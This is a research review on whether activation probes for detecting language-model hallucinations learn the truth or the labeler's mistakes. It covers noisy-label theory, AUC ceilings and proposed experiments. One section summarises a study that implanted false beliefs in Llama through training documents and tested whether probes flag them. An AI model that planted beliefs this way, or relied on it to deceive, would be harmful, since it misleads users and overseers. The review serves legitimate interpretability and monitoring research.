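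A high overall AUC can hide this weakness. Suppose a probe had an AUC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.50 on associated ones. With LLaMA's mix of errors, its overall AUC would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50, or about 0.86. That is close to the AUCs of the linear probes that learned from Claude's verdicts, so those probes could be doing no better than chance on confident errors.

The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA with LoRA to refuse 1,000 questions it got wrong while still answering 1,000 it got right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind. The version trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28 percent of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations, nearly the same as the 29.5 percent it refused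 among questions it had answered correctly. Since this training added weights inside the model, the extra capacity of a LoRA probe might not help much with associated errors either.

### Does the sorting produce the result?

The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Other measurements fit this conclusion. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token activations for different unassociated hallucinations still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, presumably because information about each person had moved the activations apart.

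However, some of the similarity comes from the method. The sorting selects errors that depend on the name at least as much as the average correct answer does, so strong attention to the name is expected in both groups. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two further tests, in which corrupting the activations at the name and at the last token also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations. But these tests are only partly independent of the sorting, because corrupting the name affects the answer mainly through the same attention that the sorting measured.

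The sorting also affects the AUCs, probably in both directions. Weak dependence on the name is a sign of guessing, and the method puts nearly all the errors with weak dependence into the unassociated group, which widens the gap between the two groups. But the researchers did not sort the correct answers, so many of them fall below the threshold that every associated hallucination exceeds. If half fall below it and the rest are distributed like the associated hallucinations, ranking answers by their dependence on the name would give an AUC of 0.75 without any information about truth. This difference may account for some of the 0.58 to 0.69 AUC on associated hallucinations.

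The sorting leaves open whether LLaMA's activations contain some other sign of error. All 1,000 associated hallucinations in the training data were labeled "wrong", so the probes could have learned to use such a sign if it were clear. Their poor performance is good evidence that any such sign is weak, at least for these four kinds of fact.

The labels were fairly clean. Software extracted the name or date from each completion and compared it with Wikidata. If they didn't match, another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether the completion and the Wikidata entry referred to the same answer. The facts came from Wikidata rather than from the model, and no labeler searched the web.

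Of the three readings, this result mainly rules out the probe as an ideal imitator of the labeler, since training on correct labels did not give the probes knowledge that LLaMA lacked. It is less clear that the probes were detecting LLaMA's beliefs. A model that writes "Chicago" because of a strong association with a person's name has not necessarily stored a false claim about that person, and may still answer "Honolulu" when asked directly. A probe that detected only fame would also have caught most of the unassociated errors and missed the associated ones, as the page views did.

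### Errors that a model repeats

Another way to find confident errors is to ask the same question many times. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's usual wrong answer. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a collection of science questions. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

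Their probes on four models had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Confident errors were again harder to detect, but the gap was much smaller than in the Wikidata experiment. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary, had AUCs of 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent errors, so in most cases the correct answers varied more than these errors did. A probe that detected only this kind of doubt would have done about as badly, so the probes must have used something else.

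The probes may have used the type of question. Trivia and science questions vary much more than sentences about people's parents, and a probe can learn which types the model tends to get wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one collection and tested them on the other, the AUCs on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. Question types specific to one collection therefore explain some of the probes' success, but probably not all of it.

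Probes often worked better on another model's activations than on the subject model's own. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.825 and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 0.874. When the researchers combined the Qwen2.5-7B probe with one on the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. One would expect this if each probe detects what its own model knows, because different models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But probes on two models with only 3 billion parameters reached 0.81, almost as high as the probe on Qwen2.5-7B. Models that small probably know fewer of the answers, which suggests that much of the signal is available from the text.

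In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models for figures that they had to calculate from company filings. On one question set, 15 to 23 percent of the answers that stayed the same across all eight resamples were wrong. Linear probes detected these errors with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output-based measures. The filings were in the prompt, and typical errors included applying the wrong operation to the right numbers, so these results don't show what a probe does when the model has stored a falsehood.

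But Wang also trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which encodes no knowledge of finance. In a pilot test on all answers, confident or not, this probe reached an AUC of 0.625. The Wikidata experiment had no such control, so its AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 may reflect little more than the wording.

### Training against an implanted belief

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer what the model believed. Slocum and colleagues instead implanted false beliefs, and ordinary truth probes mostly classified those beliefs as true. However, those probes had been trained on labels that seldom contradicted the model.

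A stricter test in the same work used labels that contradicted the implanted beliefs. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained linear probes to separate true from false, with the implanted falsehoods labeled false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, so it couldn't memorize the verdict.

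These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They failed on the most plausible ones, including every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then. A probe trained on labels that contradict what a model has learned can therefore flag claims that an ordinary truth probe would pass, provided something in the activations distinguishes those claims.

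The probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The documents used to implant the facts also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Some of the implanted facts were true, which should have stopped the probe from simply detecting implantation, but it may still have detected the unusual tone of the documents about false facts. A false belief that a model picked up from ordinary web pages would not have this mark, although it might have others.

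In the same work, telling a model the falsehood in its instructions, without any training, was also enough to make ordinary truth probes rate it as true. Yet models given only such instructions often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. A low score may therefore reflect claims in the preceding text rather than what the model stores. If a biography has already described Noether's childhood in Göttingen, a probe might give "born in Göttingen" a low score for that reason alone.

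### Errors the model could have avoided

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues looked for such errors in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts at a question. They then asked the question again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be truthful or a request from a hesitant user.

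The models now gave wrong answers to between 3 and 14 percent of the questions whose answers they knew. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The researchers measured certainty by the answer's probability, its lead over the next most likely word, and semantic entropy. The models were certain of between 9 and 43 percent of the wrong answers they gave despite knowing the right one, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

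In these cases, the subject model's stored knowledge and the labeler's verdict both contradict "Arctic fox", so a probe should flag it whether the probe reads that knowledge or predicts the verdict. Such flags don't distinguish between the two possibilities, so they are not evidence that the probe follows the labeler against the subject.

Errors that a model makes with certainty can help show what kind of state a probe reads. A probe that detected only the model's confidence in its current answer should miss these errors. Simhi and colleagues found that methods based on certainty did much worse on them than on hallucinations in general, while a linear probe did only slightly worse. This suggests the probe detected something besides certainty. It may have been the stored answer, since steering also corrected more of these errors than of the errors on questions the models could not answer.

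*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favorable picture, but it uses "probe" to mean a test question that checks whether a model knows a fact, and it doesn't examine activations. The researchers asked models to choose between two similar scientists when one detail in the description ruled out one of them. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, yet a model may choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity. Across eight versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent. Many of the errors remained even when the model had answered the relevant test questions correctly.

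In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the same scientist questions to compare ways of detecting errors. They called a question "probe-known" if test questions had shown that the model knew the facts. On these questions, three detectors that read Llama-3.1-8B's internal states had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.73, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 on TriviaQA. A method that removed influential phrases from the question and measured how the model's preference changed reached 0.91. So when a model makes a mistake, its activations may show little trace of facts it can state when asked. If so, a probe's failure to flag a claim doesn't prove that the model believes it.

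One of these detectors also improved from 0.73 to 0.90 when questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test data. Cheang and colleagues describe splitting their data at random and asked about up to four facts per person, so the same overlap could have inflated their results.

A probe might catch the subject model's confident errors by detecting a clash between the claim and what the model has stored. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested a related idea. They trained probes to detect when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model has stored, then applied them to hallucinated answers. They conclude that such conflicts don't fully account for the activation patterns of hallucinations. But they assumed that the model had stored the right answers,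 and where it hadn't, the probes would have had no clash to detect.

### Running the test with search-based labels

None of the studies covered here trained a probe on verdicts from a labeler with web search and then tested it on claims for which the subject model has demonstrably stored the wrong answer. Their labels came from Wikidata, answer keys and deliberate implanting. The studies show how well a probe can learn the truth when it conflicts with what a model has stored, but not whether the probe picks up the tendencies of a labeler with web search, such as rejecting details that are hard to confirm.

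The test would first require sorting the subject model's errors by what the model stores. Tong and colleagues show one way to do this from behavior alone. For TriviaQA, they removed the supporting text and compared the probabilities the model gave to a correct and a wrong answer. They classified an error as wrong knowledge if the correct answer received less than a quarter of their combined probability. Of 500 errors, 48 percent fit this category, and 11 percent were persistent errors on questions where the model strongly preferred the right answer without the text. However, they compared detectors on whole question sets, not on the wrong-knowledge errors alone.

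The claims that Gemini rejected would be good candidates for such a method. Gemma often stood by them when challenged, so it probably firmly believes many of them. But standing by a claim is weak evidence of belief, so researchers would need to ask Gemma about each fact several times, in different words and without showing it the original answer.

They could then compare two groups of rejected claims, matched for type of fact and how well known the person is. In one group, Gemma would give the same false answer every time. In the other, it would give the right answer every time, even though it had written the false one in its long answer. Gemini's verdict is "not supported" for both groups, so a probe that had learned only to predict the verdict should score them about equally. A probe that reads what Gemma stores should give clearly lower scores to the falsehoods Gemma believes.

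## What the probe learns when the labeler is wrong

If Llama correctly writes that Noether was born in Erlangen, but Claude rejects the claim because it finds a web page that wrongly lists Göttingen, training raises the probe's score for a true claim. Such mistakes are probably common. In the audit by Obeso and colleagues, Claude missed 19.4 percent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the correct details it checked.

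What a probe learns from these mistakes depends more on whether they follow a pattern than on how many there are. Errors are random here if, among claims with the same truth value, they are unrelated to a claim's content. Claude's errors would be random if it rejected true claims about Noether's birthplace, her students and her childhood street at the same rate. They would be systematic if it rejected true claims about the street more often because no web page mentions it.

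### Random errors

Let r be the share of false claims that the labeler flags, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. A flagged claim is either false and caught, or true and wrongly flagged. If the errors are random, r and f are the same for every activation h, so

P(flagged | h) = r·P(false | h) + f·[1 − P(false | h)] = f + (r − f)·P(false | h)

With the audit's rates, r = 0.806 and f = 0.158, the ideal probe's score becomes 0.158 + 0.648·P(false | h). A claim with a 2 percent chance of being false given its activation scores 0.17, one with a 50 percent chance scores 0.48, and one with a 98 percent chance scores 0.79. The labeler's errors squeeze the scores into the range from 0.158 to 0.806 but leave their order unchanged, provided r is larger than f.

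Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that errors of this kind change the best yes-or-no classifier only by moving its threshold. Here, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 53 percent chance that the claim is false. Anyone who knows r and f can recover the original probability from the score:

P(false | h) = (score − f)/(r − f)

A score of 0.70 then means an 84 percent chance that the claim is false. The probes on Gemma are calibrated to Gemini's verdicts, so their scores would need a similar correction before they could be used as probabilities that a claim is false.

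Random errors also affect the AUC in a simple way. Let PPV be the share of the labeler's "false" labels that are right, and NPV the share of its "true" labels that are right. To measure AUC, one picks a claim labeled false and a claim labeled true, and checks which scores higher. Both labels are right with probability PPV × NPV, and the detector then ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUC implies. Both are wrong with probability (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV), which reverses the correct order. Otherwise the two claims are both true or both false, and the result is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

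measured AUC = 1/2 + (PPV + NPV − 1)(true AUC − 1/2)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation and concludes that the detector that ranks claims best by the noisy labels also ranks them best by the truth. However, the measured AUC is lower than the true one. If PPV and NPV are both 0.8, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 appears to have only 0.77. Each noisy label also carries less information, so a probe needs more of them.

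### Students that outperform their teachers

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, showed that random errors in training labels can do little harm. They trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits. With correct labels, it misread 1.01 percent of test images. When each label had a 50 percent chance of being replaced by one of the other nine digits, the error rate rose only to 2.29 percent. With 80 percent of the labels wrong, it was 8.23 percent. The network could still learn because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits. When 80 percent of the labels are wrong, about 20 percent of the images of a 7 are still labeled 7, compared with about 9 percent for each other digit, so the correct label remains the most common.

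Guan and colleagues state that the teacher's errors have to be random. If someone had relabeled every slanted 7 as a 1, the network would have learned to label slanted 7s as 1s.

Real teachers fall somewhere in between. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2. The teacher presumably failed more often on hard questions, so its mistakes were not random. Even so, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when training included an extra term that favored confidence in its own answers. Larger students also reproduced fewer of the teacher's mistakes. GPT-4 already had more knowledge than its teacher and could draw on it when the labels were wrong. Llama usually has less knowledge than Claude with web search, so a probe on Llama has less to draw on when Claude is wrong.

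Long training can undo some of this tolerance. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained an image classifier on data with 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. At first it predicted the true class even for many of the mislabeled images, but later it memorized the wrong labels. They proved that the same thing happens with a linear classifier that has nearly as many input features as training examples. Early in training, the correctly labeled examples, which are the majority, pull the weights in a shared direction. Once the classifier fits those examples, the mislabeled ones have more influence, and the classifier can use the many remaining directions to memorize them one by one.

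The probes on the two Llama models face less of this risk because they learned from far more phrases than they have inputs. Projects that train a linear probe on a few thousand claims are closer to the conditions of the proof, so they have more reason to stop training early.

### Errors with a pattern

Many of Claude's errors are probably systematic. Claude labels a detail as a hallucination if it can't confirm it, and the web covers some subjects much better than others. It is therefore more likely to mislabel true details about little-known people than about famous ones.

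Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels whose error rates vary from case to case. The earlier formula still holds, but r and f now depend on h:

P(flagged | h) = f(h) + [r(h) − f(h)]·P(false | h)

Suppose the labeler catches 95 percent of false claims of every kind. It wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims about famous people and 40 percent of true claims about obscure ones. If 31 percent of the true claims are about obscure people, the overall false-alarm rate is about 16 percent, the same as in the audit. Now compare two claims:

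| Claim | Chance that it is false | Chance that the labeler rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| About a famous person | 30 percent | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.32 |
| About an obscure person | 10 percent | 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.46 |

If the activations reveal which person is obscure, the ideal probe gives the safer claim the higher score. It scores any claim about an obscure person above 0.5 if the claim has more than an 18 percent chance of being false. More labels would not fix this, because they would only make the probe's estimate of the labeler's rejection rate more accurate. Training depends only on the total chance of rejection, so it can't separate rejections caused by falsehood from those caused by missing web pages.

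Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan also identified patterns of labeling error that do less damage. If the labeler is equally likely to err on a true claim and a false one with the same activation, and errs less than half the time, the best yes-or-no classification stays the same even if the error rate varies from claim to claim. The order of the scores stays the same if, roughly, the labeler's error rates depend only on how likely the claim is to be false given its activation, and are highest for the most uncertain claims. This plausibly describes human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases.

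Claude's errors probably satisfy neither condition. Its instructions favor rejecting obscure claims, so its errors on them are mostly rejections of true claims. If Llama is equally sure of Noether's birthplace and of the street where she grew up, the two claims may be equally likely to be false, but Claude is more likely to reject the one about the street. However, people who appear on few web pages probably also appear rarely in Llama's training data. If Llama's confidence rises and falls with the web's coverage, the order may stay mostly intact.

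Stopping training early would not help much with errors like these. It works on random errors because the mislabeled examples have little in common, so the probe has to memorize them individually. Wrongly rejected claims about obscure people share a feature, which a linear probe can learn early. In the experiments with models that answered differently for Alice and Bob, probes trained on Bob's systematic mistakes tended to repeat them.

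Repeated checking has a similar limitation. Gemini checks each claim twice, which filters out errors that vary between attempts. Those errors are less harmful because the ones that remain are more likely to follow a pattern that a probe can learn.

### How high the AUC could go

If Claude's errors were random, they would limit the AUC any probe could reach when scored against Claude's verdicts. Obeso and colleagues mention such a limit but don't calculate it. Their audit provides the numbers for a rough estimate.

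A perfect truth detector has a true AUC of 1, so its measured AUC is

ceiling = 1/2 + (PPV + NPV − 1)/2

PPV and NPV depend on r, f and the share of claims that are false, written here as π:

PPV = rπ/[rπ + f(1 − π)]

NPV = (1 − f)(1 − π)/[(1 − f)(1 − π) + (1 − r)π]

If half of 1,000 claims were false, Claude would reject 403 of the false claims and 79 of the true ones at the audit's rates. It would accept the other 97 false claims and 421 true ones. PPV would then be 403/482, or 0.84, and NPV would be 421/518, or 0.81, which gives a ceiling of about 0.82. Changing the share of false claims would not raise the ceiling noticeably.

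A different kind of detector could not do better. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a formula for the best AUC that any scoring method can achieve when the labels are uncertain:

best AUC = 1 − E[min{q(1 − q′), q′(1 − q)}]/[2θ(1 − θ)]

Here q and q′ are the respective chances that two randomly chosen claims are labeled "false", θ is the share of all claims with that label, and E is the average over pairs. If errors are random and the detector separates true claims from false ones perfectly, q is 0.806 for every false claim and 0.158 for every true one. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the formula also gives 0.82.

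Yet the probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on LongFact, and the LoRA probe reached 0.93 on LongFact++. This may be because the probes predict both the truth and some of Claude's mistakes. Or the error rates measured on planted errors may not apply to the labels used to compute the AUCs.

The audit favors the second explanation, at least for r. Claude missed planted errors only when it had not marked them for checking. Obeso and colleagues calculated AUC only over marked details, so the missed errors would not have counted. For the marked details, r may therefore be close to 1, which would make NPV close to 1 and raise the ceiling.

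| Share of claims that are false | Ceiling with r = 0.806 | Ceiling with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20 percent | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30 percent | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 40 percent | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50 percent | 0.82 | 0.93 |

If r = 1 and the errors are purely random, the probe can reach an AUC of 0.87 when about 30 percent of the marked details are false, and 0.90 when about 40 percent are. Reaching the AUC for LongFact++ requires about 48 percent. The probe would also have to detect the truth perfectly, which no one expects of a linear probe on Llama.

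The share of false details, π, is unknown, but it can be estimated from m, the share that Claude rejected, because m = π + f(1 − π) when r = 1. For the ceiling to reach an AUC of 0.87, Claude would have had to reject about 41 percent of the marked details, and for 0.90, about 50 percent. Gemini rejected or could not confirm 35 percent of Gemma's claims. If Claude rejected the same share of Llama's, about 23 percent of the details would be false and the ceiling would be 0.83. To score above that, the probes would have to be predicting some of Claude's errors.

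That conclusion depends heavily on f. If Claude wrongly flagged only 7.9 percent of true details, half the audit's rate, the ceiling in the same example would be 0.92, and the LongFact results would be consistent with random errors. The true rate could be lower than the audit's if the model that rephrased the Wikipedia passages introduced mistakes. Claude would then have been right to flag some of the "unchanged" details, though Obeso and colleagues saw no sign of this. The rate could also be higher, since they expect real answers to be harder to check than text based on Wikipedia. In real answers, Claude may also sometimes mark a false detail but accept it, which would lower r and the ceiling.

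The human check also leaves open whether the real ceiling is above or below the probes' AUCs, because it covered only 50 details. If Claude had rejected half of the details, the ceiling would equal Claude's rate of agreement with the truth. Using the human verdicts as the truth gives a ceiling of 0.84.

Prasad and colleagues report no error rates for Gemini, so for the probes on Gemma we can only work backward from the AUC. If Gemini's errors are random, an AUC of 0.94 is possible only if the error rates among its "not supported" and "supported" labels average no more than 6 percent. That is possible for a labeler that checks everything twice, but nobody has shown that Gemini's error rates are that low.

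### What would settle the question

The most useful new data would come from human reviewers checking perhaps a thousand of the details that Claude marked in real answers, without seeing its verdicts or the probe's scores. This would give estimates of r, f and π for the claims used to compute the AUC.

It would also allow a more direct test. Among the details that the reviewers confirm as true, we could compare those that Claude rejected with those it accepted. If Claude's errors are random, the probe should score a wrongly rejected detail higher than a correctly accepted one half the time, because nothing in the activations distinguishes the two groups. If the rejected detail scores higher much more often than that, the probe is predicting Claude's mistakes.

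The ceiling calculation indicates how large a might be. In the example where Claude rejects 35 percent of details, about 65 percent of the rejected ones are really false. A perfect truth detector ranks all of these above the accepted details and ranks the others correctly with probability a, so

AUC = 0.65 + 0.35·a

Reaching 0.87 would require *a* to be about 0.62, and reaching 0.90 would require about 0.73. If the probe sometimes fails to detect falsehood, *a* would have to be even higher.

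A value above 0.5 would not show that the probe ignores Llama, because a probe that detected only Llama's uncertainty could also predict some of Claude's mistakes. Claude tends to reject obscure details, and Llama may be uncertain about the same ones even when it has them right.

Since the probes agreed slightly better with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude Sonnet, any labeling mistakes they predict are probably ones that both labelers make. A likely example is rejecting true details that no web page confirms.

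### Errors in the answer key

When the training and test labels contain the same systematic errors, a probe that learns those errors is marked correct for repeating them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found label errors even in carefully made test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and had five people review each one they checked. They estimate that at least 3.3 percent of the labels are wrong on average, and about 6 percent in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

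Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models on only the images whose labels the reviewers had corrected. The models that agreed best with the original, wrong labels tended to do worst on the corrected ones. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at learning the patterns in label errors.

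The reversal is partly expected, because a model that predicts the wrong label for an image can't also predict the corrected one. A high score on the original labels therefore leaves less room for a high score on the corrected ones. The algorithm also used predictions from ResNet-50, another model in the same family, to flag suspicious labels, which probably favored models that make similar predictions. On the whole test set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the models largely unchanged.

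Still, the result is a reason to be careful when a more powerful probe beats a simpler one on labels from the same source. The LoRA probe may have beaten the linear probe on LongFact partly because it fit Claude's mistakes better. But LoRA probes also did better on TriviaQA and MATH, where the labels were based on known answers, so at least some of their advantage seems to come from detecting real errors.

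The same work also shows that an audit can miss errors if it checks only the labels expected to be wrong. Expert reviewers examined a sample of ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16 percent of the labels, many of them on images that fit more than one label. This raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole test set from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent. The human check of Claude's verdicts had a similar limitation.

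### Training on two labelers with different biases

If a probe predicts one labeler's mistakes, it may have learned them from the labeler, or it may be detecting the subject model's own doubts about the same claims. A better test would be to train two probes on the same activations, each using verdicts from a labeler with a different known bias, and check which mistakes each probe repeats.

For a simple linear model, one can work out exactly how a labeler's mistakes reach a new claim. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, asked how much a prediction could change if some of the training labels were wrong, for example if a salary dataset reflected discrimination against women. When the model is fitted by least squares, its prediction for a new case is a weighted sum of the training labels:

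score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights z depend on the activations of the new claim and the training claims, but not on the labels. If labeler A gives the verdicts a and labeler B gives the verdicts b, the scores from the two probes differ by

z₁(a₁ − b₁) + z₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + zₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Most of these terms cancel out if the labelers disagree at random, with neither stricter than the other, but the terms tend to add up if the labelers disagree mainly about claims whose activations resemble the new claim's. Researchers normally train hallucination probes with a different loss, so the formula would be exact only for a least-squares version. That version would be easy to train, and researchers could use it to trace a suspicious score back to the verdicts that produced it.

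In the main experiment, both labelers would judge the same details in Llama's answers. Labeler A might reject anything it can't confirm, so it would wrongly reject many obscure truths. Labeler B might search only an old copy of the web and accept each detail unless it finds evidence against it there, so it would wrongly reject many truths about recent changes, such as who now runs a company. People would then verify a separate test set of true claims, some obscure and some about recent changes.

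Suppose labeler A wrongly rejects 40 percent of true obscure claims and 5 percent of true recent ones, and labeler B does the reverse. A probe that fully inherited A's bias would give true obscure claims an average score of about 0.40 and true recent claims about 0.05, and one that fully inherited B's would swap those scores. If both probes read only Llama's state, they should rank the claims in nearly the same order. The comparison should use rankings, not raw scores, because a stricter labeler raises all the scores even when its errors are random.

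Llama's own doubts would affect both probes, so they could not explain why one probe ranks obscure claims above recent ones and the other does the reverse. As a control, researchers could train two more probes on accurate verdicts, flipping a different random selection of verdicts for each. Differences between those two probes would indicate how much disagreement to expect from random errors alone.

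The probe will probably inherit some of the labeler's errors. Ferrando and colleagues found directions in activation space for whether a model recognizes a name, and a probe can use these to predict which claims labeler A will reject. The strength of this effect is harder to guess. In another field, Guan and colleagues found that labelers' individual habits can be worth modeling. They used eye photographs that 31 doctors had graded for damage from diabetes, and two doctors agreed on a grade only 55 percent of the time. The best system learned to predict each doctor's grades separately and then gave some doctors more weight than others, and it did better than a network trained on the doctors' average opinion.

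A simpler version needs only one labeler. Researchers could train one probe on Claude's labels as they are, with "insufficient information" counted as a hallucination, and a second probe on the same labels with "insufficient information" counted as supported. Any large difference in how the two probes rank obscure claims would come from this relabeling, since the activations and Claude's searches would be the same.

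The most informative test claims would be true ones that Llama gets right every time, however the question is worded. If the two probes agree on these claims but differ on ones Llama is unsure about, then Llama's knowledge limits how much of the labeler's bias a probe can learn. If they differ just as much on both kinds, the probes are following their labelers even where Llama has the right answer.
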